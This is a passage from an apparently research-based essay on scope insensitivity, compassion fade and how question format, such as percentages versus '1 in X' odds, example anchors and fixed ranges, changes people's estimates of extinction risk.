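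The effect is also less reliable than it first seemed. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate two of the original studies. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. Three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect.

Related studies test whether people care less as the number of victims rises. In an experiment from *Compassion Fade*, the average donation was 6% lower for two children than for one, and 14% lower for eight. The researchers also used activity in a facial muscle to measure positive feelings, and that activity fell too. *Helping one or helping many?*, which combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants, also found that larger groups of victims received less help.

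Other studies did not find that compassion fades as the number of victims grows. Two experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no significant difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many. In a retest of an earlier experiment, described in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, nearly 1,200 people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, but the difference explained only about 2% of the variation in their ratings. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that real online donations also contradict compassion fade. People can see several appeals side by side on a donation website, which makes it easier to notice that one would help more people.

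The evidence is therefore too mixed to show that people generally care less about larger groups. It better fits the weaker claim that concern doesn't keep pace with the size of the group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* offers one explanation, which is that images and stories trigger feelings in a nearly all-or-nothing way, so the feelings hardly respond to the number of victims.

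#### How much of it comes from the question

Some of the insensitivity may come from asking people how much they would pay. A reader of the online post *Scope insensitivity* imagines somebody who would pay $100 to save 10 swans from a gruesome death. At the same rate, saving 100,000 swans would be worth $1 million, which this person doesn't have. A smaller offer reflects their limited money and doesn't prove that they value the extra swans less.

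The response scale can have the same effect. In the retest with eight children, participants could offer at most $25 in a hypothetical donation, so anyone who would give more than about $3 for one child couldn't give eight times as much for eight.

Coleman and colleagues avoided the problem of limited money by asking for probabilities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a city of one million people, which made the difference in scale more obvious. Their median threshold for the world was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half.

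But 9.5% is still very high for anyone who counts expected deaths. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as the city, so the threshold for the world should be 8,200 times lower. Even someone who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain should require no more than

100% / 8,200 ≈ 0.012%

for the world. The median answer was nearly 800 times as high. Part of this gap could again come from the response scale, because percentages stop at 100. Some people may think that even the certain loss of one city shouldn't outrank everything else, and they had no way to say so.

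The lower thresholds also made no measurable difference to how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current problems. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method, but their thresholds and priorities were about the same as those of people without the training. Coleman and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that these priorities are fairly fixed or that people already reason roughly this way. The thresholds are also a poor guide to what people want governments to do.

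### Percentages, odds and fixed categories

Answers about very small probabilities can change enormously with the format of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on existential risk, wording changed an estimate by a factor of 750,000. The institute's research director explains what happened in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

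The institute first asked several hundred members of the public to give the risk of extinction as a percentage. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then showed the same people about ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to give the risk as "1 in X". The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 550.

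The second question changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A follow-up suggests that the examples had a strong influence. When the institute removed the least likely examples, several people gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger said they might be bad at judging such risks, or might just mean that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, their number only stood for "less likely than anything else here", and multiplying it by a number of deaths would make little sense.

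Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can test whether examples help with risks like this one, which have known answers, but nobody can check which of the two answers about extinction is closer to the truth.

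At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. They could plausibly be less easily swayed, because they have more practice with probabilities or have already thought about the risks, but the effect could still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a thousandth as much as it changed the public's, it would still change them by a factor of 750.

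People can also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. Some people who wrote a huge number for X might therefore have meant a huge risk. Risks are easier to compare with a common denominator. Out of 15 million chances, death by lightning would account for 50, and extinction would account for 750,000 according to the public's first answer and 1 according to its second.

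*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that a few participants in the institute's forecasting tournament, most of them superforecasters, gave extinction a probability of exactly 0. They probably meant that the risk was astronomically low. Replacing zero with one in a billion would barely change an ordinary average of the predictions. But if extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, it would raise the expected loss from zero to 10 million lives.

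Fixed ranges affect people's answers even for familiar quantities. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) asked American households to forecast inflation in two ways, by dividing probability among fixed ranges and by answering questions about scenarios. The same people gave different forecasts depending on the method. The gap was smaller for unemployment but still noticeable. Boctor and colleagues think the fixed ranges partly suggested the answers.

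The same could happen when experts divide probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, because seeing level 10 on the list might lead them to give it a few per cent. If this led them to move five percentage points from level 8 to level 10, and each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the move would account for more than a third of the expected impact implied by their latest forecasts.
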